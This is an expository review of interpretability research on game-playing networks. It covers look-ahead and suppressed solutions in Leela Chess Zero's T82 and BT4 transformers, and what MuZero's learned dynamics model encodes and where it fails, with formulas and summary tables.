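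Researchers can also save computation by shrinking the board. Before they worked with Leela, Hammersborg and Strümke trained agents on reduced versions of chess and searched those agents for human concepts. They later noted that standard chess attracts considerably more interest. Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, also saves computation because its rules are simple and its board can be almost any size.

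Using a smaller board keeps the training method the same but changes what the network has to learn. On a six-by-six chess board, information can cross the longest diagonal in five convolutions instead of seven, so a probe for long-range captures may succeed in an earlier layer. Hex has no material, pins or king safety, so a Hex agent can help show whether self-play tends to produce recognisable concepts, but not which chess concepts AlphaZero learned.

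Braun briefly considered using Go on 7×7 and 9×9 boards to tune his chess program with less computation. The trial games were short, the first player had a strong advantage, and the network quickly learned to predict the winner. He decided that settings tuned on these boards were unlikely to suit chess. The trials were informal and used Go, so they are only weak evidence about small-board chess.

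### What Leela Chess Zero releases

Leela's developers release both finished networks and checkpoints from training, which a study like DeepMind's requires. Hammersborg and Strümke used the T30 family of networks. They first describe its architecture as the same as AlphaZero's, then as "almost identical" when they describe their methods, and they don't list the differences. Their network has 20 blocks, like the one McGrath and colleagues studied.

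Hammersborg and Strümke tested 12 of Leela's checkpoints on eight concepts, plus a set of random labels as a control. The network first learned to represent being in check, and soon afterwards threats to either side's queen. They found this strikingly similar to AlphaZero. However, the eight concepts are only a small selection of those DeepMind tested, and all are yes-or-no questions. The number of games between Leela's checkpoints also varies, so the researchers couldn't match these checkpoints to AlphaZero's. They could compare the order in which concepts appeared but not check, for example, whether many of them emerge at around 32,000 training steps.

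### From convolutions to transformers

Leela Chess Zero's developers abandoned AlphaZero's architecture for a practical reason. The project's *Transformer Progress* (2024) says the older networks had trouble with pieces that act together from far apart because information spreads slowly through convolutions. The developers began the change in 2022 with a new policy output. According to the project's *2022 Progress!* (2023), this opened the way to replacing the whole network with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

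A transformer lets any square draw information from any other in a single layer, through an operation called attention. Leela's transformers hold a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}_i$ for each of the 64 squares. An attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, scores how much square $i$ should draw from square $j$:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{x}_i W^Q)(\mathbf{x}_j W^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}.$$

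$W^Q$ and $W^K$ are learned weights, and $d$ is the length of the lists being compared. The first term depends on what the two squares contain, and $b_{ij}$ depends mainly on where they are relative to each other. Leela's network recomputes $b_{ij}$ for every position so, for instance, distant squares can affect each other less when pawns block the board.

In August 2022, the first transformer, BT1, played about as well as T78, the strongest convolutional network. By February 2024, BT4's policy alone was 270 Elo points stronger than T78's, with slightly fewer weights and about 40% less computation per position. Monroe and colleagues later found that the complete engine was more than 100 points stronger with Leela-CF than with a convolutional network of similar size. Versions of Leela with transformers also beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

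These networks are poor copies of AlphaZero. BT4 has about eight times as many weights, and information can cross the board in its first layer, so the depth at which a concept becomes readable does not correspond directly to a depth in AlphaZero. Leela-CF also never trained on its own games. To avoid the computation self-play requires, Monroe and colleagues used games from an April 2024 reinforcement learning run in which a smaller transformer had played with 600 simulations per move.

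Attention makes the newer networks easier to inspect because a researcher can see which squares each head draws information from. Most heads in BT4 follow the movement of a particular piece. One head in layer 10 seems to find the opposing pieces that can move to a given square, but it treats a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is a bishop's move away. The developers suspect that the head responds to the right types of piece at the right sorts of distance, even when the type and distance don't match. Such a head would usually be right, so a probe for attacked squares might never expose the shortcut.

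### Research tools and the project in 2026

Leela's engine is written in C++ for fast play, which makes it awkward for experiments on activations. Yoann Poupart's LCZeroLens is a free library for analysing Leela's networks in PyTorch, which many interpretability researchers already use. Its documentation links to introductions to probing and activation patching, and version 0.4.0 appeared in 2026. Version 0.32.0 of the engine, described in Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*, made it more convenient too by letting users replace the tree search with modes based on the value or policy output.

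Outsiders can also retrain the released networks. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) trained BT4 further to play without search. In about 2,000 steps, its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and it played at least as well as before. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength. Testing a chess network only on puzzles can therefore miss a drop in how well it plays full games.

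The developers of Stockfish 19 used a strong Leela network to re-evaluate hundreds of billions of training positions. If the current Stockfish and Leela agree that one of AlphaZero's puzzle solutions is best, their agreement is therefore no longer independent confirmation.

The project is still active, but its training has run into trouble. By December 2025, chess programmers were discussing a newer network, BT5 (lucario6607, 2025, *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*). In April 2026 the developers posted an update, which Jung (2026) copied to a German chess forum as *Lc0 Status Update*. They had tried putting BT4 into the self-play loop, but every attempt only regained its previous strength. Training had also suffered interruptions since January. A storage server went offline during a move between data centres, and the transfer to its replacement stopped at about 30%. The developers didn't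 know whether they could recover the rest, and the update doesn't list what was on the server. Anyone planning to study old checkpoints would be wise to download them now.

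## Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Anyone can download Leela's networks, so outside researchers can run experiments on them that only DeepMind could run on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied one of these networks and concluded that in some positions it works out future moves even without search. They found that the network holds information about the move it would play on its next turn, and uses that information to choose its current move.

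### The network and the puzzles

The network, T82, is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million weights. It keeps a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. At the end, it scores each move using only the lists for the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Information about a move therefore has to reach those two squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

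The researchers ran T82 without MCTS, so it made one pass through its layers for each position. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, a free chess site. T82 learned by imitating searches guided by an earlier Leela network, so its training rewarded it for matching the results of looking ahead.

T82 normally receives the last eight positions of a game. The experiments needed artificial positions with no history, so the researchers trained the network a little further until it played equally well from the current position alone.

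Many chess positions don't require looking ahead, so the researchers selected puzzles that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both players. They kept a puzzle only if T82 could solve it and Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 weights, could not. T82 had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%, while Little Demon 2 had to give each no more than 10%. Little Demon 2 also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which favours puzzles with an obvious reply. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

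### Patching one square at a time

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White forces checkmate by sacrificing a knight. The knight moves to g6 with check, and Black's only reply is to capture it with the pawn on h7. That opens the h-file, which lets White's rook move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

Activation patching needs a second, similar position in which the knight sacrifice fails. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that cut T82's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly lowered the probability given by the weak network, Little Demon 2. From these it chose the change that altered Little Demon 2's output least. Such a change should mainly affect a network that detects why the combination works. In the example,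 the changed square is h6, between the rook's destination and Black's king.

The researchers then ran T82 on the original puzzle and overwrote the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move, which for a probability $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the early layers, patching h6 lowers performance the most, because that square holds the only difference between the two inputs. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, which is empty and matters only because the rook will move there later. In the late layers, it is g6, where the knight lands.

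The same pattern appears across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the researchers left out the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, and took whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle. The average was only 0.55. If the right move starts at 50%, its log odds are 0, and a fall of 1.88 leaves

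$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}} \approx 0.13.$$

A fall of 0.55 would leave 37%. The change in probability depends on the starting point, so a move that starts at 90% would still have 58% after the larger fall.

The square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect when it differs from the others. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they mention is that the replies in these puzzles are too obvious to need much computation.

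### Attention between future and present squares

If h4 holds information about the rook's move, that information has to reach g6 before the network can use it to score the knight's move. The researchers patched each attention head separately to find which ones mattered. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight is the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowers the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. This is a remarkably large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero generally has a much smaller effect.

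Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. They also looked for heads that compute what a piece could do after its future move. By inspecting examples, they found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If a puzzle's third move brings a rook to h4, for example, they block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from. The network could then still represent the rook's move but would have trouble using what the rook attacks from h4.

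They ran this test on puzzles with best lines longer than three moves, so that the third move still had consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces had little effect, so the intervention probably did not just damage the network in general.

### Reading the third move

The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts the third move from the activations. It copies the form of an attention head, scoring each square $y$ by how well its activations $\mathbf{h}_y$ match those on the first move's target square $t_1$. Leaving out a constant, the predicted probability that the third move lands on $y$ is

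$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\bigl(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}\bigr).$$

$U$ and $V$ are learned tables of numbers, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a copy of T82 with random weights. The accuracy they plot is for the square where the piece lands, although they describe it as predicting the best move two turns ahead.

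The random network shows that the probe can't find the third move by itself. Little Demon 2 would be a stricter control because it has learned a good deal about chess but can't solve these puzzles. If a similar probe could also predict the third move from Little Demon 2's activations, the 92% accuracy would be weaker evidence of look-ahead.

### Look-ahead or a familiar pattern

The three results support one another, and two of them come from changing the network's computation. They are much stronger evidence than the decoders for OpenAI Five, which only predicted future events. But the test positions were unusual, because they were all tactical puzzles that T82 solves and each has one clear best line. The results show that T82 can use look-ahead, but they don't measure how often it does so in an ordinary game.

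The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece there, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. Jenner and colleagues repeated their experiments on the other 17% of the selected puzzles, roughly 3,800, and generally found weaker effects. In these puzzles, setting L12H12's single weight to zero did less damage than removing all its other weights, so L12H12 may carry information from the third move to the first mostly in sacrifices.

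A more basic objection is that the information on h4 could describe the current position. "A rook could give check here if the h-file opened" is already true before White moves. A network that has learned many such patterns might store this fact on h4 and use it to recommend the knight sacrifice, without representing the position after the pawn's capture. The experiment on piece-movement heads is the best answer, because it suggests that T82 uses how a piece would move from a square it hasn't reached. But the network could have learned that as part of a longer pattern.

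This objection matters less if look-ahead means only that the network uses information about future moves on a line of play. T82 meets that definition on these puzzles. Showing that it steps through the line and evaluates the resulting position would require an account of the algorithm, which Jenner and colleagues say they don't have. They also studied only the best line in each puzzle, so they don't claim that T82 compares that line with others.

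### Longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to longer lines, using Jenner and colleagues' adapted version of T82. He found information about the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' turns, which are the player's third and fourth.

The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the fifth move's square often has a clear effect, but patching the seventh's has a small one, and a probe for the seventh move does only slightly better on T82 than on a random network. Cruz calls the seventh move the likely limit of the network's look-ahead. "Seven moves ahead" accurately describes the furthest trace he found, but T82 doesn't reliably work out moves that far ahead.

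Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. He numbered the squares in the order they appear. The puzzle with the knight sacrifice is a 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. L12H12 matters most in puzzles of this kind. In the 122 and 123 groups, where the first two moves land on different squares, no single head stands out.

The same patterns affect later moves. The fifth move's square matters a lot in 11223 puzzles, where the first two moves share a square and so do the next two, but hardly matters in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at different points in a line. This would be simpler than learning separate rules for each turn, and it is some evidence for a general procedure. However, he found exceptions, and he acknowledges that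 he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. As one test, he proposes trying the network on chess with slightly different rules.

### Does the network compare lines?

Learned search requires the network to compare several lines before choosing one. Cruz looked for this in puzzles with two plausible lines, A and B. He kept a puzzle only if T82 gave each first move at least 30% probability and was at least 70% confident about both moves that followed. He also excluded checkmates and required the important squares to be different. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. The four groups for which he reports patching results contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

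Patching the square of B's first move made T82 more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect. This is good evidence that T82 holds information about the later moves of both lines, but it doesn't necessarily show that T82 compares them.

The problem lies in how a network turns scores into probabilities. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be T82's scores for the two first moves, and suppose that all other moves have negligible probability. Then

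$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = \ell_A - \ell_B.$$

If a patch lowers $\ell_B$ by 0.5, the log odds of A rise by 0.5 even when $\ell_A$ hasn't changed. This happens in any network with a policy output, including one that evaluates each move in isolation. Cruz reports log odds, which don't show whether A's score or B's score changed. It would be more informative to measure whether damage to line B also changes A's score before the final step.

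His study of L12H12 suggests that the lines stay mostly separate. In the puzzles with two lines, the head moved information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between them. He saw attention crossing between lines in positions he built by hand, where two different first moves led to checkmate. He found no such positions among the Lichess puzzles, so it's hard to know whether the crossing reflects a real comparison or just an error by the head.

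*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that largely separate features support rival moves in Leela's BT4 network. The researchers trained simpler replacements for each of BT4's layers. Each replacement expresses its layer's output as a sum of features, of which only 30 are active on any square. A feature is a direction in the activations, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing knight stands here". The researchers could remove a feature and see how a move's probability changed.

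For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of BT4's two preferred moves. They measured the overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either set. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. When BT4 was confident of its choice, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%.

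Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, which fits a network that works on several moves side by side and compares their scores at the end. A small mechanism for comparing lines could still exist outside the most influential features, and the replacements are imperfect copies that, in the worst cases, capture only a little over 60% of the variation in a layer's output. But neither study shows that working out one line changes how the network evaluates another, so the case for learned search is much weaker than the case for look-ahead.

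Lin and colleagues also examined BT4 on the knight-sacrifice puzzle. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and others carried the information to g6. This is only one position, but it shows that the original finding isn't specific to T82 or to the method of patching whole squares.

Monroe and colleagues applied a related method to MAIA-3, another network built on their Chessformer design. They extracted 8,192 features, many of which respond to the squares involved in tactics such as forks and pins. Look-ahead could build on these features, but they describe the current position and don't show that the network uses future moves.

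### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Even reliable look-ahead might not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles in which the right move seems to emerge partway through T82's layers, but the network outputs a different one. They read a policy from each layer by switching off everything the later layers would add and sending the result to the policy output. Policies read from later layers play steadily better chess. The policy read just before the final layer is rated 1670 in the researchers' tournament, compared with 2268 for the full network.

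They call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer's policy favors the right move but the final layer's doesn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. A forgotten puzzle isn't necessarily a failed plan, because the network has 15 earlier chances to favor the right move without a plan. For example, early layers tend to favor captures, and the right move is a capture in 77.9% of the forgotten puzzles.

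The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important in the middle layers. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, setting one attention weight in L12H12 to zero cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still had the highest probability just before the last layer's final step. This is hard to explain as lucky guesses in the early layers, so in many of these puzzles T82 probably does look ahead but then fails to use the result.

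The moves it chooses instead are mostly quiet. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them T82 replaces a forcing solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$'s policy gives to move $m$, and $c$ is a concept's score, the layer's preference for the concept is

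$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(\text{after } m) - c(\text{before } m)\bigr].$$

A positive value means the layer tends to favour moves that increase the concept's score. Early and middle layers mostly favoured attacking the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing threats against it.

To test whether this preference causes the mistakes, the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 so that T82 gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 solved 519 that it had failed before the shift, but failed 129 that it had solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

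The experiment shows that a preference for safety affects these choices, but it doesn't isolate a mechanism that suppresses finished solutions. With the same shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The shift may simply make the network bolder, which helps in puzzles because many solutions are sacrifices. Miłosz and colleagues found that higher puzzle scores can come with weaker play in full games, so the caution may not be a mistake overall.

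Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether T82's training would have encouraged the wrong moves. They ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on each forgotten puzzle. The search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the solution. In 97.0% of cases, T82's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after T82's chosen move, so a program that played out both moves and compared the values would nearly always have corrected the error. The policy made the error in a single pass, which is further reason to doubt that it searches thoroughly within that pass.

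Lin and colleagues found a similar mistake in BT4, in a position where White's queen can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7. BT4 gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Deleting White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection to the checkmate, raised the queen move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that detects it had nearly the same effect. The researchers think the pawn made White's defences look secure, which made BT4 more likely to choose a cautious move.

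The pawn clearly has an influence, but the explanation for it is less certain. A test of one step in the explanation made g7 look open to attack by a rook, and the pawn capture fell only from 35.8% to 32.6%. Such errors are also rare, as BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

### What each experiment needed

Leela's weights were essential to all of these studies, but they weren't enough on their own.

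| Experiment | Networks | Positions | Other released items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, attention and probes (Jenner and colleagues) | T82, Little Demon 2 | Lichess puzzles | Software for converting and altering networks |
| Longer and rival lines (Cruz) | Adapted T82, a weaker network | Lichess puzzles | Code from Jenner and colleagues |
| Forgotten puzzles (Sandmann and colleagues) | Original T82, a weaker network | Lichess puzzles and their source games, computer games | The same code, Stockfish 8, Leela's search |
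| Sparse features (Lin and colleagues) | BT4 | Lichess games | None essential |

Little Demon 2 was nearly as important as T82 because it helped select both the puzzles and the altered positions. Leela's volunteers have published networks of many sizes, so the researchers didn't have to train a weak one.

The experiments also required little computing power. Jenner and colleagues needed about a day on a fast graphics processor, and Cruz needed two days on an ordinary gaming card. Training a comparable network would have required far more.

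Open weights also let other people check the results. Sandmann and colleagues reran the probe on solved puzzles with the original T82 and got 90%, close to the 92% that Jenner and colleagues had found with their adapted version. The two teams shared code, so an error in it could affect both results, but anyone can inspect it. The code could also settle a smaller discrepancy in the limits reported for the same puzzles. Jenner and colleagues say the weak network had to give the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the reply at least 50%, whereas Cruz reports 5% and 70%.

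The blog post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) set out to reproduce the experiments with the LCZeroLens library and links to a draft notebook, but its results sections contain only the words "Empty for now". The post gives the exact name of the T82 file, warns that Leela's page of best networks changes regularly, and suggests using a later checkpoint from the project's storage if necessary. Most of the findings would probably hold with a later checkpoint, but a study of one attention weight should use the original file.

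## MuZero's learned model, studied through academic implementations

Leela's search gets each new position from the rules of chess, whereas MuZero's search relies on its learned model of the game. If the model is wrong about what a move leads to, searching longer may compound the mistake. Several academic groups have trained their own, much smaller versions of MuZero to find out what such a model contains and when it fails.

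MuZero's representation function $h$ computes the first hidden state from recent observations (the last eight boards in Go, or the last 32 screens of an Atari game), and its dynamics function $g$ predicts the reward and the next hidden state after each action. The prediction function $f$ reads a policy and a value from any hidden state:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

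MuZero's search uses $h$ once, for the current position, and builds the rest of its tree with $g$ and $f$. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to exclude illegal moves and to stop when a game is over. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the current position, and its search can continue past the end of the game.

### Why hidden states need not match real positions

To train the three functions, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a stretch of a recorded game, applied $g$ to the next $K = 5$ actions, and reduced

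$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl[l^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^{p}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k)\Bigr] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The three losses compare the predicted reward, value and policy with the real reward $u$, the result $z$ and the search's move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. In Atari, $z$ is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. No term in the formula compares a hidden state with the real board or screen.

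Suppose a token stands three squares to the left of a goal, on a screen whose background is red or blue. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that reward by 0.9, so the correct value is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A model's hidden state could be a single number, the distance to the goal. $h$ would compute this distance from the screen, $g$ would subtract 1 for each step to the right, and $f$ would convert the distance into a value. The model's predictions would be perfect, but its hidden state would not encode the background colour.

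The model could use two codes for the same position. $h$ might encode "three squares away" as 3, while $g$, predicting the result of one step from four squares away, encodes it as 103. If $f$ outputs 0.81 for both codes and $g$ continues correctly from both, training would not push them together.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MuZero's model as "value-equivalent", meaning that a series of actions should yield the same total reward in the model as in the real game. Training aims for this, but whether a trained model achieves it has to be tested, especially for sequences longer than five steps and for actions the agent rarely takes.

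### Hidden states in two small control tasks

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, wrote their own implementation and trained it on two standard exercises. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it rocks a weak car back and forth until the car can climb a hill. The hidden states had only four or eight numbers, which the researchers compressed to three dimensions and plotted.

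MountainCar's real state is the car's position and velocity. The hidden states largely preserved this two-dimensional layout, although no part of the loss required it, but stretched it so that states the car can quickly move between lay close together. However, MuZero rescales every hidden state so that its smallest number is 0 and its largest is 1. In a four-number state, this leaves two numbers free, just enough for position and velocity. DeepMind's chess version has 16,384 numbers in each hidden state, so its layout could be far less tidy.

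The researchers then followed one successful run in two ways. They passed every real observation through $h$, and separately passed only the first observation through $h$ and predicted the later states with $g$. The two paths repeatedly ended up in different regions of the plot across experiments. In the token example, this is the difference between 3 and 103. The separation shows that the model uses different codes for observed and predicted states, but not that its predictions are wrong.

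To bring the paths together, de Vries and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between them:

$$\lVert h(o_1,\dots,o_{t+k}) - s^k\rVert^2.$$

With the penalty, the agents learned MountainCar faster, but their final performance was no better. The penalty gave no clear benefit in CartPole. EfficientZero, a later variant of MuZero, has a similar penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

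In another test, the agents saw the real state of MountainCar only at intervals and had to rely on $g$ in between. All of them still solved the task when they saw the state every tenth step. One agent, trained with the penalty, solved it with gaps of 200 steps, the maximum episode length, so it apparently needed only the first observation. This result is impressive for a model trained on three-step predictions, but it comes from a single run on a task with very simple physics.

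### Predictions for unfamiliar actions

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the learned model's accuracy more directly. The TU Delft researchers used the open implementation muzero-general to train 30 agents on Cart Pole and 30 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. For the Atari game Breakout, they used EfficientZero's open code without its additions to MuZero. They report 20 Breakout agents, but their table of settings lists only ten random seeds.

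For a sequence of $H$ actions, they compared the total reward in the real game with the total that the model predicted:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k \hat{u}_{t+k}\right|.$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the predicted reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. When the agents followed their usual behaviour, the error was close to zero for short sequences and grew with length, even for sequences no longer than those used in training. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the behaviour that produced their training data.

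He and colleagues next tested the model on every possible move sequence of a fixed length, which in Cart Pole meant all $2^8 = 256$ sequences of eight moves. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. The model saved at each checkpoint was most accurate for the agent's behaviour at that point in training, and early models in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander made large errors when evaluating the better behaviour the agent learned later. A search using such a model could easily overlook a better strategy because the model underestimates that strategy's reward.

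To see how much this matters for planning, the researchers ran MCTS with the learned model and with the real game, each with and without guidance from the policy. Without the policy, search in the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy apparently helps by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, policy-guided search did run into smaller prediction errors than unguided search.

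This test was harsher than normal play. To isolate the model's contribution, He et al. replaced the value output with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander, that play could continue for 128 steps, although training had covered only ten. The model also performs worst on random actions. The failure shows that the model can't replace the game's rules, but MuZero's usual search doesn't require it to.

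Some researchers study MuZero's training objective mathematically. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for provable guarantees for MuZero-style models in linear systems with random noise. Such proofs can show when predicting costs and values is enough to learn a useful model, but they may not apply to Atari games or Go, which are far from linear.

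### Turning hidden states back into boards and screens

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder network to MuZero to reconstruct the board or screen from a hidden state. They trained one such agent each for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They used the open framework from *MiniZero* (2023), which compared AlphaZero and MuZero.

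The decoded Go and Gomoku boards were accurate a few moves ahead and blurry after 20 moves. Decoded Atari screens deteriorated sooner, especially small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't reproduce the ball even when decoding the current screen, so a missing ball in a predicted screen is weak evidence about the dynamics function.

The decoder, unlike a probe, was trained together with the agent, so its loss pushed the hidden states to keep the information needed to reconstruct the screen. In Breakout, the reconstructions were mostly wrong until the researchers gave this loss a weight of about 25. The reconstructions therefore show what a MuZero network can store when it is trained to store the screen. The published MuZero had no such loss and may store much less. Training a decoder on a frozen network would be a better test of the original design.

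The researchers also decoded a search tree in Gomoku. The tree included stones placed on occupied points and moves made after a player had won, both of which MuZero's search permits. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the value output stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. That accuracy is less surprising given that DeepMind's version trains the network to keep predicting the same result after a game ends.

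Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero copes with an inaccurate model because its search averages many values. If simulation $i$ returns the true value $\mu$ plus an error $\delta_i$, then $n$ simulations give

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu + \delta_i) = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i.$$

Averaging tends to cancel errors in both directions, but a shared error of 0.2 remains 0.2 however many simulations run. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps greatly reduced the error. In Pong it made hardly any difference, which suggests that the errors mostly have the same sign. That need not hurt the agent's play, since adding the same amount to every move's value doesn't change how the moves rank.

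The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers averaged values along moves from recorded games, but a search also tries moves the agent would rarely play, and He and colleagues found larger errors for those moves. The researchers also measured error against the network's own value for the real position, so they would miss any error that affects both values equally.

### DeepMind's experiments on planning

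DeepMind's researchers mostly studied the model by changing how MuZero used it. In the original paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move in Go, about 100 times as long as in training. It played as well as AlphaZero, which had the same time but used the real rules. In Atari, performance levelled off at around 100 simulations and fell slightly with much longer searches.

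Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained new MuZero agents on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Sokoban, two Atari games and a simulated humanoid. They switched the full search on and off separately for computing training targets, for choosing moves during training, and for choosing moves in the final test. Scores run from 0% for an untrained agent to 100% for full MuZero.

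| Where the agent used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Moves during training only | 66.7% |
| Both during training | 90.3% |
| Both, and in the final test | 100% |

The policy had therefore gained most of the benefit of search by the end of training. Searching just two moves deep during training was enough for reasonable performance even in Go and Sokoban. A model that is accurate only a few moves ahead could still be very useful for training.

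The researchers also replaced the learned model with the real game during the final test. Even with 625 simulations, this raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points over the ordinary agents. A much larger gap between the learned model and the real game was found by He et al., but they had removed the value output, so their search depended far more on the model.

When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries all moves regardless of the policy, performance collapsed, even with the real game in place of the learned model. The value output was apparently unreliable after moves to which the policy gave low probability. The policy thus steers MuZero's search away from bad value estimates as well as bad predictions of what happens next.

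The original networks mattered for the long searches in Go, which outsiders could not have run at that strength. For most of their other experiments, Hamrick and colleagues trained new agents, as the academics did, but they had enough computing power for eight tasks and usually ten runs per task. The academics could also save checkpoints, change the loss and replace the model with the real game, but they had less choice of network size and game difficulty.

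### How far the small versions are from MuZero

| Study | Implementation | Games | Simulations per move in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | DeepMind's original | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | 800 in board games, 50 in Atari |
| Hamrick and colleagues | DeepMind's, tuned for each task | Eight tasks | 10 to 150 |
| de Vries and colleagues | Their own | CartPole, MountainCar | 11 |
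| He and colleagues | muzero-general, EfficientZero's code | Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Breakout | Mostly the code's default settings |
| Guei and colleagues | MiniZero | 9×9 Go, Gomoku, three Atari games | 16 in board games, 18 in Atari |

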